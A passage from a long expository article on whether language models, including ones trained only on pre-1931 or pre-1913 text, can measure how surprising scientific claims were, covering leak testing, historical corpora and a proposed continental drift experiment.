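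| *Chemical & Engineering News*' "Fascinating Findings" | 12.19 | 3.61 |
| Papers cited in *Nature*'s ten people of 2024 | 12.25 | 3.61 |
| Papers that experts named as surprising | 13.20 | 3.72 |

High perplexity can be used to identify papers that experts find surprising, but not to tell celebrated papers from retracted ones. A perplexity of about 12 is some evidence that a paper is unusual, but almost no evidence about whether it is a breakthrough or a mistake.

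The comparison is rough. The breakthrough lists cover only a few dozen papers, which editors may have chosen partly because they were surprising. Being on a year-end list also doesn't show that a result will hold up. Journals retract papers for fraud and plagiarism as well as for error, and some retracted papers may have high perplexity because they are badly written.

Perplexity also depends on wording, which is a problem for the whole method. Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms and found that perplexity changed by less than half a standard deviation, which suggests that much of it reflects content. But a single phrase can still matter a lot. In their own example, an abstract on glass-forming materials proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis, and the model gave the first token of that phrase a probability of about two in a million, or 19 bits of surprisal. The phrase names a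 method and is awkward English, so it's hard to tell how much of that surprisal comes from a surprising claim.

Differences in surprisal are also too large to use directly as penalties in a prior. The papers from *Nature*'s list have about 0.42 bits more surprisal per token than ordinary research articles, which adds up to more than 100 bits over a 250-token abstract. Used as a penalty, that would make these papers 2^100 times less likely to be true, whereas the replication results suggested a penalty of about 1.5 bits for a surprising finding. Perplexity might help to rank papers by how unusual they are, but an experimenter would need outcomes from a representative set of claims to convert it into a probability of truth.

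Zhang and Evans also found that scientists respond inconsistently to high-perplexity papers. Reviewers used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often when discussing them. In the natural and social sciences, these papers appeared more often in both the most and the least prestigious journals. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of perplexity multiplied the odds of appearing in a top journal by at least 1.72, and in a bottom one by at least 1.65. If this is the natural logarithm, an article from *Nature*'s list is only 0.29 units above an ordinary one, which raises either set of odds by at least about 16%. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that novel papers appeared in journals with lower impact factors. The studies may disagree because a paper can have unusual language in its abstract but conventional references, or the reverse.

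The pattern was the opposite in the arts and humanities, where the least surprising work appeared in the most prestigious journals and received the most citations. A model that learned from physics to treat surprise as a sign of importance would misjudge research in history.

### False more often, but more important when true

The citation studies measured influence and didn't check whether the papers were right. People refuting a false claim can cite it hundreds of times, and a true claim can get hardly any citations. Surprising findings could therefore replicate less often and still account for most great advances.

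Suppose researchers publish 100,000 findings, of which 10,000 are surprising. A quarter of the surprising findings are true, compared with half of the ordinary ones. One in 50 of the true surprising findings leads to a great advance, compared with one in 5,000 of the true ordinary ones. Then 50 great advances come from surprising findings and nine from ordinary ones. But a surprising finding picked at random has a 75% chance of being false and only a 0.5% chance of leading to a great advance.

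A prior should reflect the 75%. Raising the probability of surprising claims because some would be important if true would make the prior worse at predicting the results of experiments. Importance should instead affect which claims researchers test, since even an improbable idea can be worth testing, as powered flight was.

Zhang and Evans suggest using language models to help with this choice. A researcher would provisionally assume that a surprising claim is true and ask a model which other findings would then become more likely. The answers could point to tests that distinguish the claim from its rivals, like the one Wegener proposed for the reported glacial deposits near Boston.

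## How models are confined to historical text and checked for leaks

The models that Zhang and Evans used were trained on text about plate tectonics, bacteria and curved spacetime. To measure the prior that the literature of 1925 would have produced, an experimenter has to exclude the influence of later text. The experimenter can tell a present-day model to answer as if it were 1925, or train a new model on old text alone. The first method takes almost no effort, so it would be the obvious choice if it worked.

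### Telling a modern model to forget

In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues gave three language models an invented training cutoff and told them to ignore everything after it. When a question was directly about something that had changed, such as the US president, the models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time. When the later event was relevant but not mentioned in the question, they did so only 19.2% of the time. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should answer that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them until 2021 came after its cutoff.

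Questions about scientific theories are mostly of this indirect kind. A modern model playing a geologist of 1925 may never mention plate tectonics, but when asked which of Wegener's arguments is strongest, it may well choose one that later held up.

Some models and prompts do better. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, succeeded on about 70% of the indirect questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, had models first restate the cutoff and then recall relevant facts with their dates. Under stricter scoring of the indirect questions, this raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 51% to 66%, while asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25%. Prompting is therefore a poor way to measure a prior, because it still fails about a third of the time and the results depend so much on the wording.

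Later knowledge can also affect an answer without leaving a visible trace. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions, some settled before any model's training data ended and the rest after all of it had. If an instruction to forget worked perfectly, the models would forecast both sets equally well, but it closed only 48% of the gap. The gap was largest for models trained to reason at length, although 98.8% of their written reasoning passed a check for references to later events. The later questions might have been harder, which the paper tests well by comparing two models on questions settled in late 2024. The model whose training data covered those months did much better, even though the two were about equally good on questions that were new to both.

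Imitating the style of a period used to be difficult too. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A program trained to estimate when prose was written placed the continuations in the twenty-first century most often. A smaller model fine-tuned on period passages fooled the program but didn't fully fool experts, who were asked to pick the authentic passage out of four. They chose the authentic passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time.

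Newer models have largely solved the dating problem. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra usually gets within four years of the year it is told to write from. But these models still exaggerate. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" too often, and the women are too pious. A model playing a geologist of 1925 might likewise reject continental drift more firmly than most real geologists did, while its knowledge of later science pulled the answer toward accepting it. Nobody could tell from the answer how much each error contributed.

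Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Time Machine Experiments* that training, not role-play, should limit what a model knows.

### Collecting and transcribing old text

Two of the largest historical models are talkie, described in *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), and TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026).

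| | talkie | TypewriterLM |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) | 13 billion | 7.24 billion |
| Historical text | 260 billion tokens | 54 billion tokens |
| Cutoff | End of 1930 | 1913 |
| Main sources | Books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents, case law | Harvard Library's collections (97.7%) |

Talkie's builders chose the end of 1930 because United States copyright has expired on works published up to then.

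All this text was on paper, so software had to read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues measured how much transcription errors matter by training models on different transcriptions of the same texts. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on the output of conventional text-recognition software reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer recognition software, built on modern AI models, makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts into the transcription, so the team is developing its own.

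Cleaning can also remove evidence. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, describes a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish printed between 1800 and 1918. To remove badly scanned text, the cleaning program deletes any line of four or more words if fewer than 55% of them consist of letters. The deleted lines held 52% of all the digits in the scanned text, because the rule also catches tables and price lists. It would delete the Lambeth Company's row, with its one name and three numbers, from Snow's table of cholera deaths. Training on text cleaned this way could give a model the arguments about cholera without many of the numbers.

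### Keeping later text out

Selecting texts by their library catalogue dates can let later writing past the cutoff. TypewriterLM produced answers about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, both after its cutoff. Luo and colleagues traced the leaks to journals and other series, whose catalogue date can be the year the series began. This error is particularly serious for the history of science. The *American Journal of Science* began in 1818, so a 1968 volume with articles on plate tectonics could be dated 1818.

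Old books can also contain newer writing. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has an updated preface. A modern preface would probably say that Wegener was right about the main point of his book. Translations cause a similar problem. One of Kocur's sources classified books by the period of the original work, which let in Polish translations of Proust from the late 1930s. Kocur discovered this only after training the models, and estimates that later text from this source makes up 0.04% to 0.38% of the corpus.

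Builders therefore also search the text itself. Talkie's builders used a program that looks for short sequences of words typical of later periods. Kocur read examples of each candidate word in context, rejected many of the words, and searched for the rest, such as "Hitler" and "Gestapo". The rejected words included "Stalin", which was a surname in the newspapers of 1914, and the Polish words for aeroplane, airfield and tank, which were all in print by 1918. Dates also caused false alarms. One encyclopedia's "1989" was a misreading of 1289, and a 1908 loan agreement had repayments running until 1968.

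A filter that is too strict would remove the earliest writing about a new idea. For example, a filter that treated "continental drift" as a modern phrase would delete most of the debate about Wegener, including his critics' arguments.

Talkie's filter missed some text from after the cutoff. When asked who was president in 1936, the model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal legislation, with some wrong dates. The announcement attributes this answer to the 13-billion-parameter model in one place and to an earlier, smaller version in another. It also says the larger model can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

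TypewriterLM's builders released its corpus, so anyone can search it for the source of a leak. Talkie's builders released the model in April 2026 but not its training text. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) hoped they would publish the text later.

### Tokenizer and training

Before training, a program called a tokenizer fixes the list of tokens the model can use. A tokenizer made from present-day text would include recent words, so Luo and colleagues built a new one, with 32,000 tokens, from their historical corpus.

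The main limit on training is the amount of text. A common rule of thumb recommends about 20 tokens of text for each parameter. Talkie has 20, while TypewriterLM has about 7.5 and was trained on its corpus 2.6 times over. Libraries can add to the text from 1913 only by scanning more of what survives. Talkie's builders think they could collect well over a trillion tokens. They also hoped to release a larger model, comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3, in the summer of 2026. No announcement of its release has come to light, and the tests in *Chronologic*, from September 2026, used the 13-billion-parameter version.

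Historical models are still weak. TypewriterLM correctly answers 43% of the questions on the easier part of a school science test. Guessing would get about 25%, and a modern model roughly half its size gets 77%. If a historical model gives continental drift a low probability, the cause may be the literature it was trained on, or it may be the model's failure to follow the argument.

Talkie's builders provide a useful control, a model with the same design trained on modern web text. Talkie does worse than the control on standard tests, but removing the questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halves the gap. An experimenter could test how well both models follow arguments that don't depend on modern knowledge. If talkie did as well as the control, a low probability for continental drift would more likely reflect its training text than an inability to follow the argument.

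### Teaching a historical model to answer questions

After this training, a model can only continue text. To make it answer questions, builders fine-tune it on examples of instructions and good responses, a step called instruction tuning. Modern examples would teach the model modern knowledge and habits.

Talkie's builders first turned old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, into instructions and responses. They then had a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie towards the ones it rated higher. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations between it and another modern model, Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably makes talkie's behaviour less true to its period. After similar training, an earlier version answered in the style of internet lists.

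Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every response to use only words from a particular passage printed before the cutoff, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". A modern model wrote the first 1,000 instructions, people checked them, and a version of TypewriterLM trained on them wrote many more. A modern model also filtered the results, leaving 287,860 instruction-response pairs. Restricting the vocabulary keeps out modern words, but a modern model that helps choose the examples can still favour certain opinions.

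The judge that rated talkie's answers during tuning was supposed to reward it for following instructions. But the judge had modern knowledge, and it might have given slightly lower ratings to a well-written answer that denied that continents move. A prior obtained by asking the tuned model questions could reflect this bias. An experimenter can avoid the problem by calculating the prior from the untuned model's probabilities instead.

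### Testing for leaks with dated events

A model trained only on text from before a cutoff date should assign lower probability to descriptions of later events than to descriptions of earlier ones. Talkie's builders measured its surprisal, which rises as probability falls, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times*. Surprisal rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

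Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, dated between 1700 and 2025. They gave each model a description of each event and its year, then divided the surprisal by the text's length in bytes (roughly, letters) to compare models with different tokenizers. The historical models' surprisal began to rise around their cutoffs, while a modern model's stayed flat and fell slightly for recent events.

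A rise in the average can hide individual leaks, so the team also asked the models to explain each event and say when it happened. They kept the 1,744 questions that a modern model, Gemini, could answer correctly, and Gemini also marked the answers. The strict standard required the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard, whose results are in brackets, didn't require the year.

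| Model | Events before its cutoff | Events after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, untuned | 2.9% (8.8%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| talkie, tuned | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| TypewriterLM, untuned | 0.9% (6.1%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on the larger set | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |

The models could explain almost none of the later events, but they could explain few of the earlier ones either. If TypewriterLM had read as much about later events as about earlier ones, it should have recalled about 72 of the 1,168 later events (6.2%), but it recalled about one. Leaks are therefore probably rare, but the test can easily miss them. Talkie, for example, recalled none of the 1,025 later events by the strict standard, even though its builders say it has information about the United Nations.

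### What *Chronologic* adds

*Chronologic* tests whether a model can represent a period well and whether later knowledge leaks into its answers. It has 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897, and most of the correct answers come from the texts.

Untuned talkie was the best of the seven models tested when they were scored by the probabilities they gave to authentic and wrong answers. On gap-filling questions based on period passages, it chose the authentic answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for its modern twin. The order reversed when models wrote their own answers. On the same kind of question, tuned talkie scored 6.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0%.

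For a text-trained prior, the probabilities matter more than the written answers, so this is encouraging for historical models. But Underwood and colleagues think no model yet scores well enough to be used to study how the probability of a statement varied with time, country or genre. Measuring how a theory's prior changed between 1912 and 1955 would be such a study.

They also point out that training on text from before 1931 doesn't teach a model how the decades before then differed from one another. When a question called for the style of a particular year, tuned talkie's answers sounded on average about 13 years too late. So a model doesn't necessarily reflect the views held in its cutoff year. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, and only text from its last nine years could mention special relativity. The model could give Einstein's theory a lower probability than the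 physicists of 1913 did simply because most of its training text is older than the theory.

### Surprise at an event is not disbelief in a theory

A model could assign a high probability to another European war and still assign a very low one to a description of a particular battle in 1943, because the description contains names, dates and details that nobody could have guessed. These probabilities are also separate from the answers a model gives when asked for its opinion. The Decoder reports that talkie, when asked directly, answered that a second world war was unlikely because the nations had had enough of fighting, but also warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe.

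New vocabulary alone can account for a lot of surprisal. Kocur put period words and words from after 1918 into matching sentences. For the largest Polish model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the later words. At that rate, a new ten-letter word would add about 31 bits to the statement of a theory, whether or not the model treated the theory itself as improbable.

The event tests also target the wrong kind of leak, since a geology textbook from 1970 could teach a model that continents move without mentioning any wars or presidents. A better check for a model with a 1925 cutoff would be to ask it about later findings in geology, such as the magnetic stripes on the sea floor. Even this wouldn't catch everything, because a model that defended Wegener well might have learned how from a modern history of the debate.

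### Texts and knowledge that are missing

Even a corpus with no leaks is an incomplete record of what people knew. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving texts overrepresent people who could write, publish and have their work preserved, and that scanning and text recognition add biases. Papers in the Royal Society's corpus make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, although its library books include science too. Harvard's collections lean towards American publications, so a later model built from the same library might learn mainly the American view of continental drift.

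Talkie and TypewriterLM are trained mainly on English text, so their training data would lack Wegener's original papers and most of Einstein's. Talkie's builders started with English because checking the sources requires people who can read them well, and they plan to add other languages. Kocur built a Polish corpus alone, but the largest Polish model has only 349 million parameters. The corpus also lacks the best collection of the period's Polish press, because the national library's website blocked access to the text when Kocur was collecting it.

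Much scientific knowledge was never published. Lorentz's despairing letter to Poincaré about Kaufmann's results was private, so it would be missing from the training data of a model trained only on the published physics of 1906. Researchers also learn from colleagues which instruments to distrust and which experiments failed without being reported. Wood had to visit Blondlot's laboratory to find out what was wrong with N-rays.

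## What historical models do with later scientific ideas

Since Hassabis proposed his test, several teams have given historical models problems that later scientists solved. Two experiments are the most relevant to how such a model treats a theory from after its cutoff. One used physics from about 1900, and the other astronomy from before Copernicus.

### GPT-1900 and the puzzles of modern physics

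Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, built GPT-1900 for a project called Machina Mirabilis. He wanted to see whether a model whose knowledge came only from pre-1900 writing could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. He trained the 3.29-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion tokens of old text, then on about 290 million tokens of physics, and then on examples of conversation.

Hla measured something close to a text-trained prior by comparing a model's log-odds for pairs of terms, one from classical physics and one that later turned out to be correct. The model gave higher odds to the classical terms, and training on the physics texts widened the gap.

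The difference is in the direction that a penalty on modern physics would produce, and strikingly, expert writing increased it. But the comparison mixes disbelief with vocabulary, because nineteenth-century physicists used the classical terms constantly and the later ones rarely or never. Srey and colleagues' two-context contrast would help separate these effects. If a later term is equally far behind the classical one in both contexts, the whole difference is due to vocabulary.

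Hla gave the model results that classical physics couldn't explain, to see whether it could propose a theory. Classical theory implied that a hot object should give off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which it doesn't. Light can knock electrons out of a metal, and the energy of each electron depends on the light's colour but not its brightness, which is hard to explain if light is a continuous wave. The prompts on relativity included a thought experiment about a person in an accelerating lift.

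These prompts supplied much of what physicists had to work out for themselves. According to *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla's description of one version, the model's task is to reason through why nineteenth-century physics fails to explain the observations. A physicist in 1900 first had to decide that there was a failure worth explaining. The prompt about the lift supplies even more. A model that stated the equivalence principle after reading about the lift would not have made the leap of imagination that Zahavy considers essential.

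*AI能否实现"爱因斯坦式"的科学突破* ("Can AI make an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"), by the journalist Zhang Jiaxin (2026), summarizes a report in *Nature* on the results. Asked about the photoelectric effect, the model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in quanta. Most attempts failed, producing plausible phrases from old physics books with little sign of understanding how the observations were related.

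Even the good answer may have drawn on the literature. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes explained X-rays as irregular pulses in the ether, so the model could have come close to light quanta by applying a published idea to ordinary light. Einstein also went further, proposing that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the light's frequency. This implies that a graph of the electrons' maximum energy against frequency should be a straight line, which separate pulses alone don't predict.

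*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) argues that a system must keep a risky hypothesis long enough to test it, which GPT-1900 did not do. The paper divides discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks, and puts general relativity among the frameworks. Its table lists examples of AI discoveries for solutions and equations, but has only a question mark for frameworks.

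### A judge that knows the answer

Hla also trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. A modern language model, whose training data covered the later history, rated the answers. A yes-or-no verdict can convey up to one bit about the right answer, so 20 well-chosen verdicts could in principle pick out one theory from a million. The version mentioned above had gone through 385 training steps, so its good answers could reflect information from the ratings as well as inferences from the old texts.

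Hla chose step 385 because the model's score on his physics test peaked there, at 0.58 on a scale the description doesn't define. He names a later version as the best. His list *GPT-1900 Drafts*, published under the user name mhla, includes about 15 other versions trained by reinforcement learning. Trying many versions is normal in machine learning, but a good answer from the best of them is weaker evidence than the same answer from a single planned attempt.

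Hla's own notes give further reasons for doubt. In *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, he writes that the standard model's 22 billion training tokens include some text from after 1900, although the description of the *Pre-1900 Corpus* says all its documents are from before 1900. He therefore trained a separate version from a cleaner starting point, with physics texts filtered for anachronisms.

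Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, which Hla calls the foundation for his physics models, builds on training with physics texts from before 1905. Planck introduced energy quanta in December 1900 to explain the radiation of hot objects. If a model trained on these texts produces the idea that energy comes in packets, the idea may come from Planck's work in the training texts. Those texts couldn't have supplied a good answer about general relativity in the same way, because nobody published the theory before 1915.

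The comparison of terms is better evidence than the answers because it doesn't depend on a judge's ratings, but it concerns only ranking. The answers concern proposing ideas, and even the successes are hard to credit to the model because the prompts and rewards helped it.

### Training a model on astronomy without Copernicus

In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, independent researcher Francesco De Bernardis tested whether a language model would write that the Earth moves after training on astronomy that held the Earth was at rest. He started with 2,851 texts from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly old books. He avoided works on astronomy and other sciences, and deleted passages about the Earth's orbit, Copernicus, Galileo and related subjects. He trained a model with 110 million parameters on the remaining text, then trained a copy of it further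 on pre-Copernican astronomy and philosophy, including works by Ptolemy, Aristotle and Sacrobosco.

Each model completed 112 prompts 15 times, and a modern model, Claude Haiku 4.5, labelled the 1,680 answers:

| Label | General text only | After geocentric astronomy |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Clearly asserts that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Develops or considers a moving Earth or central Sun | 5.1% | 4.0% |
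| Clearly favours a central or motionless Earth | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Astronomical, but with no clear position | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Training on geocentric books made the model less likely to take a geocentric position, and the drop is probably not due to chance (p = 0.014). De Bernardis thinks the model mainly learned the cautious style of medieval scholars. The share of answers containing phrases such as "it would seem" rose from 11.6% to 20.2%.

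Felin and Holweg's account would predict the opposite, that training on geocentric books makes a model endorse a geocentric universe more often. But the result is weak evidence against their account, because the judge rated about 94% of the answers as only partly coherent. When asked to continue a sentence about the seasons, the model trained on geocentric books wrote that "the whole earth moves on its axis, and revolves naturally about one center", and then that this motion seems to be "a fixed sphere". De Bernardis describes such statements as local statistical recombinations, meaning that the model combined familiar phrases without a consistent picture of the universe.

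Some of these statements may not have been new combinations. In *De Caelo*, one of the books in the training data, Aristotle describes Pythagoreans who thought the Earth circles a central fire. Ptolemy's *Almagest*, also in the data, argues against a rotating Earth. The filter should have removed such passages, but De Bernardis accepts that it may have missed some.

The type of prompt also mattered. About four-fifths of the mentions of a moving Earth came from prompts phrased as questions. The model trained on geocentric books mentioned a moving Earth in only 1.9% of its answers to the astronomy prompts, several of which asked why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Copernicus explained that this happens when the Earth overtakes the outer planets as they all circle the Sun. Mentioning that the Earth moves is easier than using its motion to explain the paths of the planets.

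De Bernardis then trained a larger modern model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same collection of old astronomy books, adjusting only a small number of added parameters. Geocentric answers rose from 8.2% to 15.9%, while heliocentric (Sun-centred) ones fell from 21.4% to 2.7%. The share of explanations using premodern ideas, such as celestial spheres, rose from 31% (35% in another of the paper's tables) to 65%. The geocentric share of these premodern explanations stayed at about 24%. De Bernardis concludes that the training mainly changed how the model explained astronomy, and that it took geocentric positions more often as a result.

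The fall in heliocentric answers suggests that this conclusion is too mild. The odds of a geocentric answer against a heliocentric one rose from about 0.4 to 5.9, a shift of 3.9 bits. Even among premodern explanations, the heliocentric share fell from 12.7% to 2.2%, a shift of 2.5 bits. The old books therefore did count against heliocentrism, by roughly as much as one fossil find in the continental drift example would offset.

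These bits measure how often the model wrote each kind of answer, so they aren't a prior in the strict sense. De Bernardis didn't ask either model to compare the two systems, and didn't show either one the phases of Venus. Qwen also almost certainly knew modern astronomy, and a little extra training can't remove that knowledge.

### How much small size explains

Small models can reproduce the opinions of a period before they can produce a sustained argument for them. wal.sh's *presci-6L256d* describes a model with 17.7 million parameters and a cutoff of 1543, the year Copernicus published his main work. The model generates text that places the Earth at the centre of the universe, but it can't sustain an argument across a paragraph. De Bernardis's model, about six times as large, had much the same problem. He suggests that its main limitation was that it couldn't stay consistent over several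 sentences, and he leaves open whether a larger model could develop a coherent alternative to Ptolemy.

GPT-1900 is much larger again, but it is still weak. On the school science test also used for TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues found that it answered 36.7% of the easier questions correctly and 23.9% of the harder ones, the latter no better than guessing. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with less than half as many parameters, got 50.8% and 28.2%, so a lack of parameters can't be the only problem.

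The training text probably explains much of the difference between GPT-1900's and GPT-2 XL's results on the test. GPT-1900 was trained on 22 billion tokens, or about 6.7 per parameter, which is a third of the usual recommendation. Some of that text is badly transcribed. One newspaper in the corpus begins "knowledge OF the vile work or snow". GPT-2 XL was also trained on modern text, which probably covers more of the test's subject matter.

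Talkie is a better guide to what a historical model can do with enough training text. Levine and colleagues found that it performs about as well as its modern counterpart on basic language and number tasks. They also tested historical models on computer programming, an idea from well after 1930, giving them a few example programs in Python and 100 attempts at each new problem.

The historical models solved far fewer problems than the modern ones, and every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoding program by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It apparently used the fact that decoding reverses encoding, although it needed the example to work from. Results on this test improve slowly but steadily as the models get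 larger.

That is encouraging for ranking, where somebody else states the new theory and the model only has to work with it. Krestnikov's mathematics models had only 86 million parameters, so even a small model can have a measurable preference between short statements. Proposing general relativity takes a long chain of correct steps, so small size alone would make GPT-1900 fail.

Larger models and more data may not be enough for proposing new scientific ideas. Zhang describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model plenty of clean data from simulated planetary systems that followed Newton's laws, and no old texts that could have misled it. The model learned from the data, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and all of them were wrong.

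### Which model fits which case

Historical models now exist for all three episodes, though none fits its episode perfectly. The last column gives Luo and colleagues' results on the easier science questions.

| Case | Model | Training text | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera | TimeCapsuleLLM | London, 1800–1875 | 1.22 billion | 30% |
| Special relativity | GPT-1900 | English, mostly before 1900 | 3.29 billion | 37% |
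| General relativity | TypewriterLM | English, 1700–1913 | 7.24 billion | 43% |
| Continental drift | talkie | English, up to the end of 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |

TimeCapsuleLLM is the least capable of these models. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* calls it a hobby project and says its output isn't consistently coherent. Given the opening words "It was the year of our Lord 1834", it described protests in London and mentioned Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary at the time. Its cutoff of 1875 is also 20 years too late for the dispute between Snow and the Board of Health. Farr came to accept the importance of water after the epidemic of 1866, so a prior learned from texts up to 1875 could penalize Snow's theory less than one learned from texts up to 1855.

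Hla built *GPT-1905*, which is a closer match for special relativity than GPT-1900. It has the same number of parameters but was trained on about 40 billion tokens of text, all from before 1905. Hla writes that the model has learned about Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not about special relativity. Since its training data consist of books and newspapers, it may have learned Lorentz's theory mostly from summaries.

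TypewriterLM's cutoff comes two years before the final equations of general relativity, but much of the work leading up to them was in German. Talkie fits its case, continental drift, best because its cutoff falls in the middle of the debate, the arguments on both sides were available in English, and it is the strongest of the four models.

Talkie's cutoff is too early to include the American writing of the 1940s and early 1950s, where the penalty on drift was probably largest. Hla's *GPT-1964* has a suitable cutoff, but he warns that it is "mostly useless" because he overtrained it on newspapers. The books in its training data stop at 1922, so it would have missed nearly all the geology textbooks and conference volumes on drift. Luo and colleagues mention the Ranke-4B models, which have cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. Comparing these models could show how the penalty changed during the earlier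 part of the dispute.

No known published study tests a historical model on continental drift or germ theory. Levine and colleagues suggest testing talkie on later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines, but report no results.

### A test of continental drift

A decisive test would measure both the prior and how far evidence moves it. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) offers a method for measuring the second. A model receives a hypothesis, such as the claim that a drug makes a particular gene less active, then receives findings from earlier studies one at a time and gives a new probability after each. A finding's weight is the change in log-odds it causes, given here in bits.

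A finding that raises the probability of continental drift from 10% to 20% has a weight of 1.17 bits. It has the same weight in a model with a lower prior if it raises the probability from 2% to 4.4%. Measuring the weight separates a low prior from a failure to respond to evidence, which a single probability for drift can't do.

An experimenter could start with the untuned version of talkie and many pairs of statements in the language of 1930, some saying that the continents have moved and others that they have always been where they are now. The two-context contrast would give a prior for each pair, and the spread across different wordings would indicate how far to trust the average. The experimenter would then add findings to the prompt:

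| Finding | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Traces of ancient ice on the southern continents | Evidence already in print by 1930 |
| European and American rocks that indicate different magnetic poles | A new kind of evidence, from the 1950s |
| Magnetic stripes that mirror each other across an ocean ridge | The evidence that settled the dispute |
| Invented stripes with no such symmetry | Whether the model notices what the pattern implies |
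| An unrelated finding of the same length | Whether any extra text changes the answer |

The prompt would have to explain the later findings without modern terms such as "plate tectonics". It should also leave out what they imply about the continents, since drawing that conclusion is part of the test. If the invented stripes raised the probability of drift as much as the real ones, the increase would be due to the subject rather than the evidence.

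The experimenter can check the updating without deciding how strong each finding really is, by separately asking talkie how probable the finding is under each theory and comparing the resulting Bayes factor with the finding's weight. If talkie rates the stripes as eight times as probable under drift but its log-odds rise by only one bit instead of three, it is updating less than its own likelihoods imply. If it rates them as equally probable under both theories, either the literature has shaped its likelihoods or it has misinterpreted the prompt. Comparing it with its modern twin on matching problems about an invented planet would help distinguish these two explanations.

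Zhang reports that the 1930 model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so leaks need a separate check. Before showing talkie any evidence, the experimenter should test whether it already favours the real stripe pattern over the invented one.

To avoid choosing claims with hindsight, the test should also include a hundred or more other disputed claims from 1920s geology, such as Wegener's overestimate of how fast Greenland was moving and the reports of ancient glaciers near Boston. People who don't see the model's answers should choose the claims, and they should include some that proved wrong as well as some that proved right.

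Talkie is available to download, so researchers could run this part of the test without training a new model. Repeating it with the literature of 1955 would be harder because many American books and journals published after 1930 are still under copyright. The experimenter would also need separate collections of American and British geology to find out how much the penalty depended on the country.

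## Recent models and science published after their training data

The results of a drift test on talkie would depend on how well its builders had kept later text out of its training data. Current models allow a simpler test, using findings first made public after a model's training cutoff, which can't have leaked into its training data. *BioStudyBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biomedical studies, lists cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026 for its eight models and uses only papers that first appeared after June 2026. It excluded 95 candidate papers because they had earlier preprints. Not every developer states a cutoff, though. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) notes that Qwen3, the model it uses for its main experiments, has no official one.

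### What happens when a finding is missing

A model's parameters hold only what it learned in training, so it has to evaluate later findings against the older literature, as geologists in 1925 evaluated continental drift.

One risk is that a model rejects a true result. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 finding about drugs that act on an opioid receptor. In mice, one such drug strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends in August 2025, predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025, because the claim was so new and narrow. When asked for a date, it gave November 2029.

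The forecast combines the chance that the claim is true with the chance that somebody tests it and publishes in time, so a low forecast isn't quite the same as disbelieving the claim. If a claim has an even chance of being true, and the chance that anyone will publish a test of it by the deadline is one in ten, the right forecast is 5%. Reading that 5% as a prior would penalize the claim by more than four bits when it should get no penalty.

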